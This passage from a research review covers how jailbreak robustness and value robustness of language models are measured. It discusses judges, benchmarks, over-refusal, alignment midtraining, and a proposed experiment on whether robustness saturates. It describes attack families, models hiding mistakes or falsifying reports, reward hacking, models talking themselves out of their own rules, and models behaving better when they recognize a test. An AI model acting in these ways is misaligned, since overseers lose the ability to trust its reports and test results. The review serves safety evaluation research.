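Comparing ASRs between kinds of harm is also risky. A higher ASR for adult content than for hate speech may only mean that the adult-content requests chosen for the test were easier to get a model to answer. The comparison would make sense if both sets of requests were sampled from what users actually ask.

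### Rankings that depend on the procedure

Nguyen and colleagues tested how much the choice of procedure can change a ranking of attacks. They ran eight attacks on three small open models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B) using the same 50 harmful requests. They scored the results with keyword matching, a fine-tuned classifier, and Qwen3-30B following the StrongREJECT instructions. The table shows the results for three of the attacks, combined across the three models.

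| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into languages with little training data | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

The translation attack ranked first with keyword matching and with the classifier, but last with Qwen3-30B. The classifier gave the translation attack a far higher success rate than Qwen3-30B did and the fictional scenario a far lower one, so the judges differ in more than overall strictness.

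Changing the budgets reversed another ranking. On Vicuna, with Qwen3-30B as the judge, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of goals and the fictional scenario on 32%. But the rewriting attack ran five separate searches and could draw up to 25 responses per goal, while the fictional scenario got one. When the fictional scenario got five responses and the rewriting attack was limited to one search with up to five, the fictional scenario succeeded on 66% of goals and the rewriting attack on 16%.

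The number of responses may be only part of the reason, because the experiment also reduced the number of starting points by running one search instead of five. The new limits didn't equalize computation either, because the rewriting attack makes extra calls to revise and check its prompts.

In a third experiment, the researchers sent each unchanged request 100 times to Llama 2. With one response each, none of the 50 requests had succeeded under any judge. With 100 responses each, the ASR was 100% by keyword matching, 80% by the classifier and 50% by Qwen3-30B. An informal reading of the responses put it at about 42%.

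Nguyen and colleagues didn't repeat the complete runs, so they don't claim that any of the differences are statistically significant. They also hadn't validated Qwen3-30B as a judge, and their records don't fully specify which responses each judge saw, so some of the 93-point gap for translation may come from how the procedure selected responses. The study used three small models and 50 requests, which is too few to establish which attacks are best in general but enough to show that a ranking can depend on the procedure.

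### The MLCommons benchmark and the resilience gap

A tester can avoid many of these problems by producing both numbers in the same experiment. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, present a test from the industry consortium MLCommons that gives each request to a system twice, once as written and once transformed by an attack. The system, the settings and the judge stay the same. The resilience gap is the resulting drop in the share of safe responses:

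$$\mathrm{RG}=\mathrm{safe}_{\text{baseline}}-\mathrm{safe}_{\text{attack}}$$

The benchmark has 264 requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm, and the researchers tested eight open-weight systems. They implemented 12 known single-message attacks and excluded one from the analysis because of a problem with the judge. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% with one, a resilience gap of 7.57 percentage points. For violent crime it rose from 1.56% to 16.67%, although the baseline figure is only 3 of 192 responses.

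The gap varied widely between systems. It averaged about 21 points for the three smaller ones, which, given the overall average, implies a mean close to zero for the five larger ones. Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it.

Maple and colleagues can't yet explain why these three systems looked safer. The systems may not have understood some disguised requests, or the judge may not have understood disguised answers. The systems may also have refused because they recognized the form of an attack, in which case they might refuse harmless requests in the same form. Some of the systems may really be robust to these attacks.

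A negative gap also doesn't mean that every attack failed, because the benchmark averages over attacks. If ten attacks each succeed 5% of the time and an eleventh succeeds 70% of the time, the average is 10.9%, slightly below the benchmark's overall baseline, but an attacker would use the eleventh. In the benchmark's results, role-play and template attacks drew unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, while encoding tricks and several other categories did so 12% to 15% of the time.

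The judge is a larger concern. On 859 human-labeled calibration responses, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. These error rates can't apply to the whole benchmark, because a judge that flags 37.9% of safe responses would report an unsafe rate of at least about 38% for any system, and the reported rates were 11.08% and 18.65%. The calibration responses must have been much harder to judge, so the judge's error rates on the benchmark are unknown. It is plausible that the judge wrongly flags safe responses more often when they follow an attack, because such responses are harder to judge. If so, part of the gap comes from the judge. A false positive rate 7 points higher under attack could account for most of the average gap.

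Results from different versions of the benchmark aren't comparable either, as Maple and colleagues themselves warn. In version 0.5, MLCommons tested 39 models, all of which did worse under attack, and the gap for text models was 19.8 points. The fall to 7.57 doesn't show that models became safer, because the systems, requests, attacks and judge all changed.

The resilience gap also needs to be reported with its two components. The gap is zero both for a system that refuses everything and for one that complies with every harmful request, because an attack can't make the second system any worse.

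Like other tests with fixed attacks, the benchmark gives only a lower bound on risk. It doesn't cover conversations in which the attacker builds on earlier replies, agents with tools, or attackers who modify the weights. It also doesn't show how much effort a new attack would take. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* comes closer by estimating attack costs, but only for chemical, biological and cyber attacks.

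### Holding usefulness fixed

A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate (ASR) of 0%, so comparing two models' ASRs is fair only if they answer harmless requests at about the same rate.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found this tradeoff in results from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tended to be worse at answering harmless ones on OR-Bench-Hard, with correlations between -0.67 and -0.77. Five of the eight benchmarks reward refusing harmful requests, while OR-Bench-Hard is the main check on refusing harmless ones, so a model could raise its average score by refusing more of everything.

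A defense can lower the attack success rate (ASR) but also make the model less useful. *ASGuard* (2025) reports that the Circuit Breaker defense reduced the ASR of one attack on Llama 3.1 to 0%, but refused so many harmless requests that its score on a combined measure fell to 30.6.

Ordinary tests of usefulness can miss a defense's tendency to make a model refuse harmless requests. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) compared defenses on science, mathematics and programming tasks, and on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound risky. With two of the defenses, the model refused fewer than 1% of the ordinary tasks on average, but its refusal rate on XSTest was 8 and 16 percentage points higher than the undefended model's.

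One solution is to set a limit, such as refusing at most 5% of harmless requests that sound risky, and to compare ASRs only at that limit. Suppose filter A has an ASR of 12% and refuses 2% of these requests, while filter B has an ASR of 6% and refuses 10%. If tightening filter A until it also refuses 10% lowers its ASR to 4%, filter A is better at that level, despite its higher original ASR. Matching refusal rates is easy with a filter that has an adjustable threshold. For safety training, which has no such threshold, the developer would need several versions of the model at each level of defense effort.

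### Joining results across years

Attacks improve, so a model tested in 2026 usually faces a harder test than one tested in 2024. The most direct way to compare them is to run the newer attacks on the older model too. Suppose each model resisted 73% of the attacks in its own test. If the 2024 model resists only 27% of the newer attacks, robustness has improved considerably, even though the original scores are the same.

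Item response theory, which exam boards use to compare students who took different tests, turns this reasoning into a formula. In the version that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use, the probability that model $m$ responds safely to item $j$ is

$$P_{mj}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_m-b_j)}}$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the model's robustness, $b_j$ is the item's difficulty, and $a_j$ measures how sharply the item separates weaker models from stronger ones. In the example, if every $a_j$ is 1 and the 2024 attacks have a difficulty of 0, the 2024 model has a robustness of 1 because it resists 73% of them. It resists 27% of the newer attacks, so their difficulty is 2. The 2026 model resists 73% of these newer attacks, so its robustness is 3.

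*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used a similar approach to put models from different years on one capability scale, even when they had not taken the same tests. The scale depends on overlap between tests. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) uses model versions that took tests from several periods. For example, a May 2024 version of GPT-4o has results on 17 tests dating from 2024 to 2026. Using a version this way works only if it hasn't changed between tests.

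Robustness results for commercial models can be hard to compare because companies often update the models without notice, as Rando and colleagues point out. Saved responses can help detect a change. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues queried 16 model services again with 500 prompts each and correctly identified 13 of the 14 distinct models by comparing the answers with older ones. But if a company has withdrawn the old model, nobody outside the company can run new attacks on it.

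Tests can also overlap if they all include some of the same prompts. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) uses such anchor prompts to compare safety between languages. It excludes prompts that models answer safely less than 5% or more than 95% of the time, because these prompts provide little information about differences between models. Anchors in a yearly test would need the same check, since every model in 2026 may refuse a prompt that was difficult in 2024.

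Robustness may not fit on a single scale, though. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' data, one factor explained only 47% of the differences between models, while three explained 77%. Adaptive attacks also make comparison harder, because each model faces different prompts. The common item then has to be a combination of a goal, a search procedure and a budget, and the tester has to preserve any model the search uses to write its attacks.

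Testers should also keep the raw responses, so that a later judge can score both old and new results. Biroli scored the same 12 million responses from a small Qwen2.5 model with two judges. The success rate per response was 4.4% with one and 0.3% with the other. If one study had used the first judge and a later study the second, the same model would have seemed about 15 times harder to attack.

This kind of check requires more than scores. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the saved data from earlier studies wasn't detailed enough to reanalyze. Nguyen and colleagues recommend keeping every prompt and response in order, along with failed calls, the reasons for stopping, and the judge's exact version and instructions. Some of this material is dangerous to publish, so MLCommons keeps its full records for authorized auditors and researchers.

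### The case against full standardization

If everyone used the same requests, attacks, budget and judge, many of these problems would disappear. But developers can train on a public test, deliberately or by accident, and its scores may then not predict how a model handles new prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested models that detect harmful prompts. The most accurate one on public prompts, Qwen3Guard-8B, got 91.0% of them right but only 33.8% of 145 prompts written for the study. The new prompts were also less explicit, which may explain some of the drop.

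Chouldechova and colleagues argue that using the same procedure is neither sufficient nor necessary for a valid comparison. If a developer adds a benchmark to a model's training data, the same test no longer measures the same thing. Conversely, a test of toxic speech in Canada needs different prompts in English and French, but can apply one definition of toxic speech to both. The threat model should stay the same, and each result should come with enough detail about the procedure for others to check it.

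MLCommons keeps its attack prompts and the details of its judge private, partly to prevent training to the test, so most outsiders have to trust the results. The protection is incomplete for now because the 264 underlying requests come from a public practice set.

The conflict is sharper in comparisons over time, because anchor prompts have to stay in use for years and so have more time to leak. A tester can keep the anchors private and replace some each year. The tester can also compare a new model's results on old anchors with its results on fresh prompts that were equally difficult for earlier models. If the new model does much better on the anchors, it may well have been trained on them, and the tester can no longer use them to link its results to those of earlier models.

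## Robust refusals and robust values

Attack success rates mostly measure refusal robustness, which is how reliably a model declines forbidden requests under attack. Value robustness is how reliably the model's choices express the intended values under pressure, whether or not the right choice is a refusal. An agent that keeps a company's accounts may never receive a forbidden request, but it could still hide a mistake or break a rule to finish a task, and an attack success rate for weapon requests doesn't measure either failure.

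### Four senses of having a value

People who claim that a model has a value, such as honesty, can mean four different things:

- It knows the value. The model can explain what honesty requires and recognize a lie. A quiz can test this.
- It prefers the value by default. The model tells the truth in ordinary situations, when nobody pushes it to do otherwise.
- It keeps to the value under pressure. The model still tells the truth when a user argues, assigns it a role, offers a reward or runs an automated search for words that make it lie.
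- It keeps the value through further training. The model still tells the truth after a developer has trained it on something else. Tulu 3's loss of resistance to jailbreaks in its later training stages is the same kind of failure for refusals.

A value can hold up against one kind of pressure and not another. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) tested ten models on conflicts between values. When the models had to make an immediate, binding choice with high stakes, they gave more weight to security and conformity and less to tradition. But when the questions presented values in a negative light, all ten models turned against conformity and five other values. A tester who used only the high-stakes choices would have concluded that pressure strengthens conformity.

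### Three cases

Suppose a model refuses every request that contains a word from a list, such as "explosive". On a test whose harmful requests all contain listed words, its ASR is 0%. But it also refuses to help a student with an essay on explosive population growth, and it helps anyone who describes a bomb without using a listed word. Its refusals are brittle and aren't evidence that it holds any value. Testing it on harmless requests with the listed words and harmful requests without them would reveal the problem.

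A system can have high refusal robustness even if its model has poor values, because an excellent filter can block nearly every answer about weapons. Without the filter, the model would give those answers. It may also falsify a test report or flatter a user into a bad decision, which the filter isn't designed to detect. Improving the filter lowers the ASR further but doesn't change the model's values.

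A kind model that people can deceive about the facts has the opposite problem. Suppose an attacker poses as a nurse treating a poisoned child and asks which dose is lethal, and the model answers to help save the child. A judge who sees only the answer counts a successful attack, and the harm may be just as great as if the model had been malicious. But the model acted out of concern for the child, so more training in kindness might not help. It might need better ways to check who is asking. Kindness and careful checking aren't entirely separate, though, because an agent that really cared about the outcome would check a story more carefully when a mistake could kill someone.

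### The jailbreak argument

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the value loading problem: how to get a value into an artificial agent so that the agent pursues it as a final goal. JD Pressman, who writes about AI, argued in 2025 that language models had basically solved this problem, and that people failed to notice because they were busy complaining about jailbreaks. An argument on the forum LessWrong replies that jailbreaks are exactly the evidence that matters:

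1. Text alone can put any large language model into an unaligned mode.
2. If text alone can put a system into an unaligned mode, the system hasn't internalized its values.
3. So language models haven't internalized their values.
4. Solving the value loading problem requires a system that has internalized its values, so language models haven't solved it.

On this argument, models understand human values to some extent and prefer them by default, but this preference is not reliable enough to count as internalized.

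Pressman conceded in reply that "solved" was an overstatement and that "generalize" would have been a better word than "internalize", but still claimed that models contain a usable description of human values, which nobody knew how to produce in 2014. A developer could use that description to guide a system even if some prompts would make the model stray from it.

Pressman also argued that a text predictor is only part of an agent. The right prompts would probably get a person to say nasty things too, if someone could remove their inhibitions and erase their memory between attempts. A complete agent could have a planner that detects when events differ from its predictions, and a separate mechanism that stops unacceptable outputs. Pressman expects jailbreaks to become rare as developers work harder to prevent them, but admits that existing mechanisms like these have failed and that it's hard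 to know how close the problem is to being solved.

Pressman and the critic disagree less than it first seems, because Pressman mostly defends the claim that models have learned what humans value, while the critic mostly denies that models keep to those values under pressure.

The second premise is the weakest. If internalized values must withstand every input, few people have internalized any, since con artists, cults and interrogators can get many decent people to act badly. People may be much harder to manipulate than models, but nobody has tested them under the same conditions, in which attackers can try thousands of times and the target remembers none of the earlier attempts.

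The premise also treats internalization as all or nothing, no matter how hard a jailbreak is to find. If internalization comes in degrees, a single jailbreak shows only that it is incomplete.

The first premise also has a problem, because a harmful answer doesn't necessarily mean the model is in an unaligned mode. Someone who deceives the kind model about a poisoned child gets a harmful answer without changing what the model is trying to do. Other jailbreaks might change the model's aims, for example by getting it to play a villain who lies and sabotages throughout a long task. Both count as successes in an ASR.

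A weaker version of the argument holds despite these objections. A developer who relies on a model's values to keep it safe across billions of conversations needs failures to be extremely rare, even when people look for them. Current models don't meet that standard. How far they fall short depends on how much effort it takes to make them act against their values, and on whether more training increases that effort.

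### Documents about well-behaved AI

Training on values can count as defense effort, measured in tokens, documents or training steps. One way to do it is to change the documents about AI that a model is trained on before it is trained as an assistant. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Each was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining data, a higher-quality mixture used at the end of pretraining. For two of the models, they added synthetic stories, articles and papers about AI systems facing high-stakes choices, which made up about 1% of the data. The AI always chose well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

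The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a scenario and offering an aligned and a misaligned action. The added documents covered scenarios like those in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook, and the researchers wrote no documents for them.

| Training data | Misaligned choices, covered questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
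| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The improvement on the textbook questions suggests the model learned more than the answers to particular scenarios. However, random picks would score 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% probably reflects a weak preference more than a tendency to misbehave. The documents seem to have given the model a default preference where it had almost none.

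The effect lasted through supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization. When instructed in the system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Surprisingly, the model trained on text about misaligned AI also chose it less often than the ordinary model.

Tice and colleagues varied when they added the documents, which also changed the amount. Adding them throughout took about 5.5 billion tokens, while adding them only in a short final stage took 0.5 billion. After post-training, the two models chose the misaligned action 13.2% and 15.2% of the time, respectively. Eleven times as many tokens made little difference, but the later documents may have had more effect per token, so the comparison can't separate amount from timing. The researchers reworded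 the prompts and swapped the order of the answers, but they did not try to persuade the models to change their choices.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested the same documents on a model similar to the reasoning model o4-mini. One copy was trained on roughly 340 million tokens about aligned AI, another on the same amount about misaligned AI, and a third on neither. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and similar tasks, without safety training that could obscure the documents' effect.

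On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the three models ranked in the expected order, but with smaller differences. The effect faded on tests that were less like the training documents. The model trained on documents about aligned AI and the one trained on documents about misaligned AI scored about the same on five of seven chat tests. On the other two, the first model did better on a blackmail scenario and worse on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. On agentic tasks, such as coding problems that a model could pass only by cheating, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

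OpenAI tried only one amount of training and suggests that 340 million tokens may not have been enough. It used no adaptive attacks either. One chat test came close to an adaptive attack, because the researchers had selected real conversations that reliably led models to deceive, but the conversations stayed fixed. So neither study can show whether value robustness saturates. Together they suggest that a preference can look strong on questions resembling the training data yet be undetectable when the model works as an agent.

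### Deep values and shallow features

Training data often doesn't show whether a model has learned a value or something that happens to accompany it, such as the wording of harmful requests. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that separates the two.

A model first sees a user make several choices in which a value and a surface feature always go together. For example, the user always prefers an assistant that avoids harm and writes formally over one that is fair and writes informally. The model must then predict whether the user would choose an assistant that avoids harm but writes informally or one that is fair but writes formally. Predicting the first means that the model generalized from the value rather than the style. The deep value generalization rate is the share of predictions that follow the value, and guessing would give 0.5.

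Across nine models and more than 100,000 answers, the rate was 0.30. Showing the model 5, 20 or 40 of the user's choices made almost no difference. Telling the model to follow the underlying value raised the rate only to 0.33, and asking it to reason first lowered it to 0.25. The rate also varied between values, reaching 0.51 for tradition.

A low rate may not be a mistake, since the user's choices fit either explanation and some people do care about style. Ashkinaze and colleagues had people check the materials but told them which value or combination was involved, so the checks don't show how well people would do on the same task. The models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, are also old. Most importantly, the benchmark measures how a model infers a user's values from examples in its prompt, not the model's own values or how further training would change them. The flat result from 5 to 40 examples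 therefore isn't evidence that value training saturates.

The design would still be useful for testing safety training. A developer could train a model on data in which the harmful requests are also the ones with hostile wording, then test it on polite harmful requests and hostile harmless ones. Repeating the test after each round of training would show whether the model was coming to value avoiding harm or just becoming more sensitive to hostile wording.

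### How early expressed values settle

In *Value Drifts*, presented at ICLR 2026, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured when models acquire their opinions during post-training. They asked Llama 3 and Qwen3 models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each response supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral.

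Let $v_t(s)$ be the average probability of stance $s$ on a topic at training step $t$. For a training phase from step $t$ to step $t'$, the researchers define

$$\text{drift magnitude}=v_{t'}(s)-v_t(s),\qquad \text{drift time}=\frac{\text{steps to get near the highest or lowest }v(s)}{\text{total steps}}$$

where "near" means within the 95% confidence interval.

Fine-tuning the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised the probability of a neutral stance on immigration by 0.38. The drift time was 0.09, which means the model was near its most neutral after about a quarter of the first of three passes through the data. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions, barely changed neutrality but raised the probability of support by 0.15. Neither dataset was designed to teach opinions about immigration.

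Preference training on two standard datasets usually changed the stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues traced much of this to the data rather than to saturation. The preferred and rejected answers mostly differed in style and took similar stances, so the model could learn little about values from them. The researchers then made 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. With these pairs, direct preference optimization raised support for immigration by 0.53. Proximal policy optimization, a form of reinforcement learning that penalizes the model for moving far from its starting point, left support almost unchanged. Weakening the penalty allowed larger changes.

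A curve of values against training steps can therefore level off because the data lacks contrast or because the algorithm limits how much the model changes. Adversarial training of classifiers can stall for a similar reason when the training attack never gets stronger. The study also measured only what models express when asked. An opinion that settles after 9% of training might become harder to change during the rest, and these measurements wouldn't detect it.

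### Varying the amount of value training

The most direct evidence on dose comes from *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, by Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026). They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships, either by following a charter that shares out the work by fixed rules or by picking the cheapest crew. They trained models on up to 1 billion tokens of midtraining, half documents about dispatchers who follow the charter and half ordinary text. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples of the task in which the charter and the lowest price always favored the same crew, and tested them on cases where the charter and the lowest price favored different crews.

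In a second version of the fine-tuning, 164 of the examples (2%) showed the AI violating the charter by choosing the cheapest crew. The table gives the share of test choices that followed the charter. The control models were trained only on ordinary text before the same fine-tuning.

| Model and midtraining tokens | Ambiguous examples only | Control, ambiguous examples only | With 2% conflicting examples |
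|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, 1 million | 18% | 21% | 7% |
| Gemma 3 12B, 5 million | 39% | 29% | 7% |
| Gemma 3 12B, 19 million | 49% | 18% | 9% |
| Gemma 3 12B, 50 million | 65% | 22% | 9% |
| Gemma 3 27B, 5 million | 48% | 40% | 5% |
| Gemma 3 27B, 19 million | 46% | 32% | 6% |
| Gemma 3 27B, 50 million | 62% | 26% | 8% |
| Gemma 3 27B, 190 million | 75% | 43% | 5% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, 20 million | 84% | 53% | 15% |
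| GLM-4.5-Air, 190 million | 90% | 37% | 13% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, 1 billion | 89% | not tested | 17% |

With ambiguous examples, more midtraining gave the Gemma models a stronger default preference for the charter, with no clear plateau. The largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, leveled off at about 90%, though its 20-million-token version used an earlier training recipe, so that comparison is rough. The conflicting examples nearly erased the preference at every amount of midtraining tested, even though they contained at most about 200,000 tokens, roughly a thousandth of the 190 million in midtraining.

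The results don't establish that resistance to conflicting training had saturated. The rates with and without conflicting examples are close to opposite ends of the scale, where rates are least informative. Suppose overturning half of GLM's charter choices took 20 conflicting examples after 20 million tokens of midtraining and 80 after 1 billion. Resistance would have quadrupled, but the rates at zero and 164 examples might look much the same. Most results also come from one training run, so some differences between them could be due to chance. The Gemma 3 27B controls, which were never trained on text about the charter, ranged from 26% to 43%.

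Baines and colleagues also varied the pressure against the charter by raising the price of the crew it favored. As the price rose, GLM kept following the charter after ambiguous fine-tuning, but followed it less and less after the 2% fine-tuning. A full test of value robustness needs to vary both the value training and the pressure against the value, as this experiment does on a small scale.

The same models show that quizzing a model can reveal little about how it will act. The versions of GLM with and without conflicting examples knew the charter about equally well and were about equally likely to endorse rules over profit in conversation, but one followed the charter in 90% of its choices and the other in 13%. In a related experiment with reinforcement learning, a model sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning but still picked the cheapest crew.

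*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) shows a different relationship between the amount of training and its effect. They trained models to be moderately cautious with money, so that a model would take \$40 over a 50% chance of \$100 but would still give up a sure \$5 for a 75% chance of \$600. The teacher was a copy of the model with a written description of this character in its prompt. The amount of training mattered more than nearly every detail of the description. Two Gemma models hardly changed until they had trained on about 2 million tokens, then improved sharply, while two Qwen models improved early and leveled off.

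Stopping at 1 million tokens would have made the Gemma models look untrainable. The Qwen plateau is also hard to interpret. The same Qwen models behaved much more cautiously when the description was in their prompt, so they were capable of caution and the limit may lie in the training method. On tests that changed the format of the decision, the best trained Qwen models chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time, more often than their prompted teachers. Dhoot and colleagues didn't attack the trained models, so these curves measure only default preference.

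The kind of training matters too. Kutasov and colleagues found that a small dataset can do as well as a much larger one of a different kind. A developer could therefore see gains level off with one dataset when training on another would still help.

### Attacks and training that oppose the values

*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) tested a 27-billion-parameter model before and after moral training, using attacks that give the model a persona. In scenarios where the model acted as an agent, the attacks worsened its ethical score by an average of 0.162 before the training and 0.031 after. The confidence intervals are wide because responses tended to fall at two extremes. But the training also reduced the model's accuracy on ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgments, from 78.0% to 66.5%. The comparison is evidence that value training can help under attack, but it has too few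 data points to show where the benefit ends.

Further training can put more pressure on a model than any prompt. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained the open model gpt-oss-20b on a constitution of five rules, including rules against causing harm and gaming evaluations, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. Without the constitution training, the share of these requests that got a seriously harmful answer rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps. With it, the share was 60% after 60 steps, but by 120 steps the two models were about equal. When the researchers kept rewarding the constitution on some of the other prompts, the share rose more slowly, reaching 65% after 120 steps.

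Character training therefore made the model take more steps to corrupt, but did not prevent the corruption. Testing only after 60 steps would have exaggerated this benefit, and testing only after 120 steps would have missed it. The rule against harm doesn't seem to explain the delay, because character training without that rule slowed the corruption about as much.

The models' reasoning suggests that they retained knowledge of the rules. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the character-trained models generated reasoning that their rules didn't apply, for example because a homemade blade was "just a small weapon". The original model did this before 34% of its harmful answers. Such a model outwardly resembles the kind model that someone has deceived about the facts, but it generates the excuse itself.

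Some effects of the character training did last. Unlike the original model, the character-trained models hardly lied more on an honesty test after learning to answer the disguised requests. Results elsewhere are also mixed. Khursheed and colleagues cite studies in which training on a constitution or against scheming survived later reinforcement learning. But *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that fine-tuning on synthetic documents didn't stop a model from becoming broadly misaligned once it had learned reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is graded). The paper notes that developers probably use far more data to teach a constitution, so training on more data might work better.

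### Refusals and test recognition as confounds

A model's score on a test of values can rise just because the model refuses more. Suppose a test has 100 questions that pit protecting people against respecting their freedom, and a judge scores how strongly each response favors protection. If a refusal gets the top score on 60 of the questions, a model that refuses everything will look protective even though it never weighed the two values. Safety training that increases refusals will then seem to strengthen protection, caution and respect for the law together. Such training may also create a false plateau, since the score stops rising once the model refuses all 60 questions.

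The shift toward neutrality in *Value Drifts* may partly be an example of this. WildChat contains conversations with GPT-3.5, which often gave neutral answers that resembled refusals. Of the relevant examples, 72.3% were neutral. A model trained on these examples might have learned to value balance, or just to avoid taking sides. Testers can reduce the problem by using questions that no reasonable model would refuse and reporting the refusal rate next to the score.

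Test recognition is harder to remove. Let $q$ be the share of test scenarios that a model recognizes as tests, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be its rates of misbehavior when it does and doesn't recognize them. The measured rate is

$$m=q\,m_1+(1-q)\,m_0$$

Suppose the model never misbehaves when it recognizes a test and misbehaves 10% of the time otherwise. If training raises $q$, the fraction of tests it recognizes, from 20% to 80%, the measured rate falls from 8% to 2%, although the model behaves as before in real use. More training could push the measured rate to zero and make the values look perfectly robust.

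Documents about AI safety are especially likely to have this effect, because they describe the scenarios that testers use. OpenAI raises this possibility for its own results and those of similar studies. In its chat tests, the model trained on documents about aligned AI and the one trained on documents about misaligned AI both did at least as well as the one trained on neither. The models may have recognized the tests, or the documents may have made it easier for them to learn good behavior later. The study didn't measure whether the models recognized the tests, so it can't distinguish these explanations.

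Asking a model whether it is being tested gives only a rough estimate of $q$, since the model may recognize a test without reporting it. A tester can also place the same choice in a scenario that looks like ordinary work, such as an accounting task with a chance to hide an error, and compare the results with those from obvious tests. If more training reduces misbehavior in the obvious tests but not in the ordinary-looking ones, it has probably changed the model's recognition of tests more than its values.

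## An experiment that could tell whether value robustness saturates

An experiment to test whether value robustness saturates has to vary both the amount of value training and the effort an adaptive attacker puts into making the model act against its values. A search of work published up to early December 2026 found no study that does this with models that generate text.

### The closest studies

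Howe and colleagues varied attack effort and defense effort together, but only on classifiers. Their one test with generated text varied only the attack and the model's size. Baines and colleagues varied value training from 1 million to 1 billion tokens, but they tested the values with conflicting fine-tuning and higher prices, not with an attacker who revises prompts. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* compared models with and without moral training under five fixed attacks. *Open Character Training* (2025) compared two levels of character training under one fixed attack, in which the model continues a conversation that its untrained version began. The models with the fuller training stayed in character more often, but two levels are too few to show where robustness starts to level off.

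*CoDeL* (2026) trained an attacker and a defense in turn for ten rounds to protect agents against prompt injection, and the attack success rate (ASR) fell gradually from 29.4% to 3.2%. With the attacker frozen, the ASR fell from 40.4% to 4.5% within three rounds and then flattened. The same method can therefore produce an early plateau or a long decline, depending on whether the attacker keeps learning.

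*FORK* (2026) tested every version of its attacker against every version of its guardrail. Averaged over the attackers, the ASR fell from 51.0% to 36.5% after the first guardrail update and to 32.7% after the second, then stayed between 32.7% and 37.5% after the last two. This looks like saturation, but the test had only 65 cases, all also used in training, and the spread from 32.7% to 37.5% amounts to about three cases. Neither study trained values, and each measured the ASR at one attack budget instead of the effort needed to reach a fixed risk.

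### A proposed design

The following design is a proposal that nobody has yet run.

| Part of the design | Setting |
|---|---|
| Model sizes | 3, 14 and 72 billion parameters, from one family |
| Value training | 2, 8, 32, 128 and 512 million tokens, plus a control with none |
| Training runs | Three for each size and amount |
| Attack classes | Three, none of which appears in the value training |
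| Attack budgets | Five, each four times the last |
| Tests | 200 scenarios that call for judgment and 200 harmful requests |
| Over-refusal | At most 5% of harmless requests that sound risky |
| Human audit | 200 responses for each model and attack class |

This makes 54 trained models. They all start from the same family of base models and go through the same capability training. Each also trains on 512 million tokens of synthetic documents, with neutral documents filling the remainder so that models with more value training don't also get more training overall. Several parts of this design come from Canale's protocol for measuring how alignment scales with model size. Canale also requires that general ability stay within a set limit, such as 2 points on a standard test.

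The mix of value documents must be the same at every amount, because their type matters as well as their number. When Baines and colleagues removed the worked examples from the documents for their 12-billion-parameter model, the share of choices that followed the charter fell from 65% to 37%. A developer who ran out of worked examples at the larger amounts and used more general descriptions instead would create a plateau unrelated to saturation.

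Training all 54 models on the synthetic documents takes relatively little compute, about $5\times10^{21}$ operations at about six operations per parameter per token. This is less than a thousandth of what it takes to pretrain one 72-billion-parameter model on 18 trillion tokens, the amount reported for the Qwen2.5 family. Later capability training and the attacks would take additional compute.

#### The attackers

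Each model needs an attacker fitted to it. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* did this by training a new attacker from scratch against every combination of model and defense, using 15 harmful behaviors, and testing it on 85 others.

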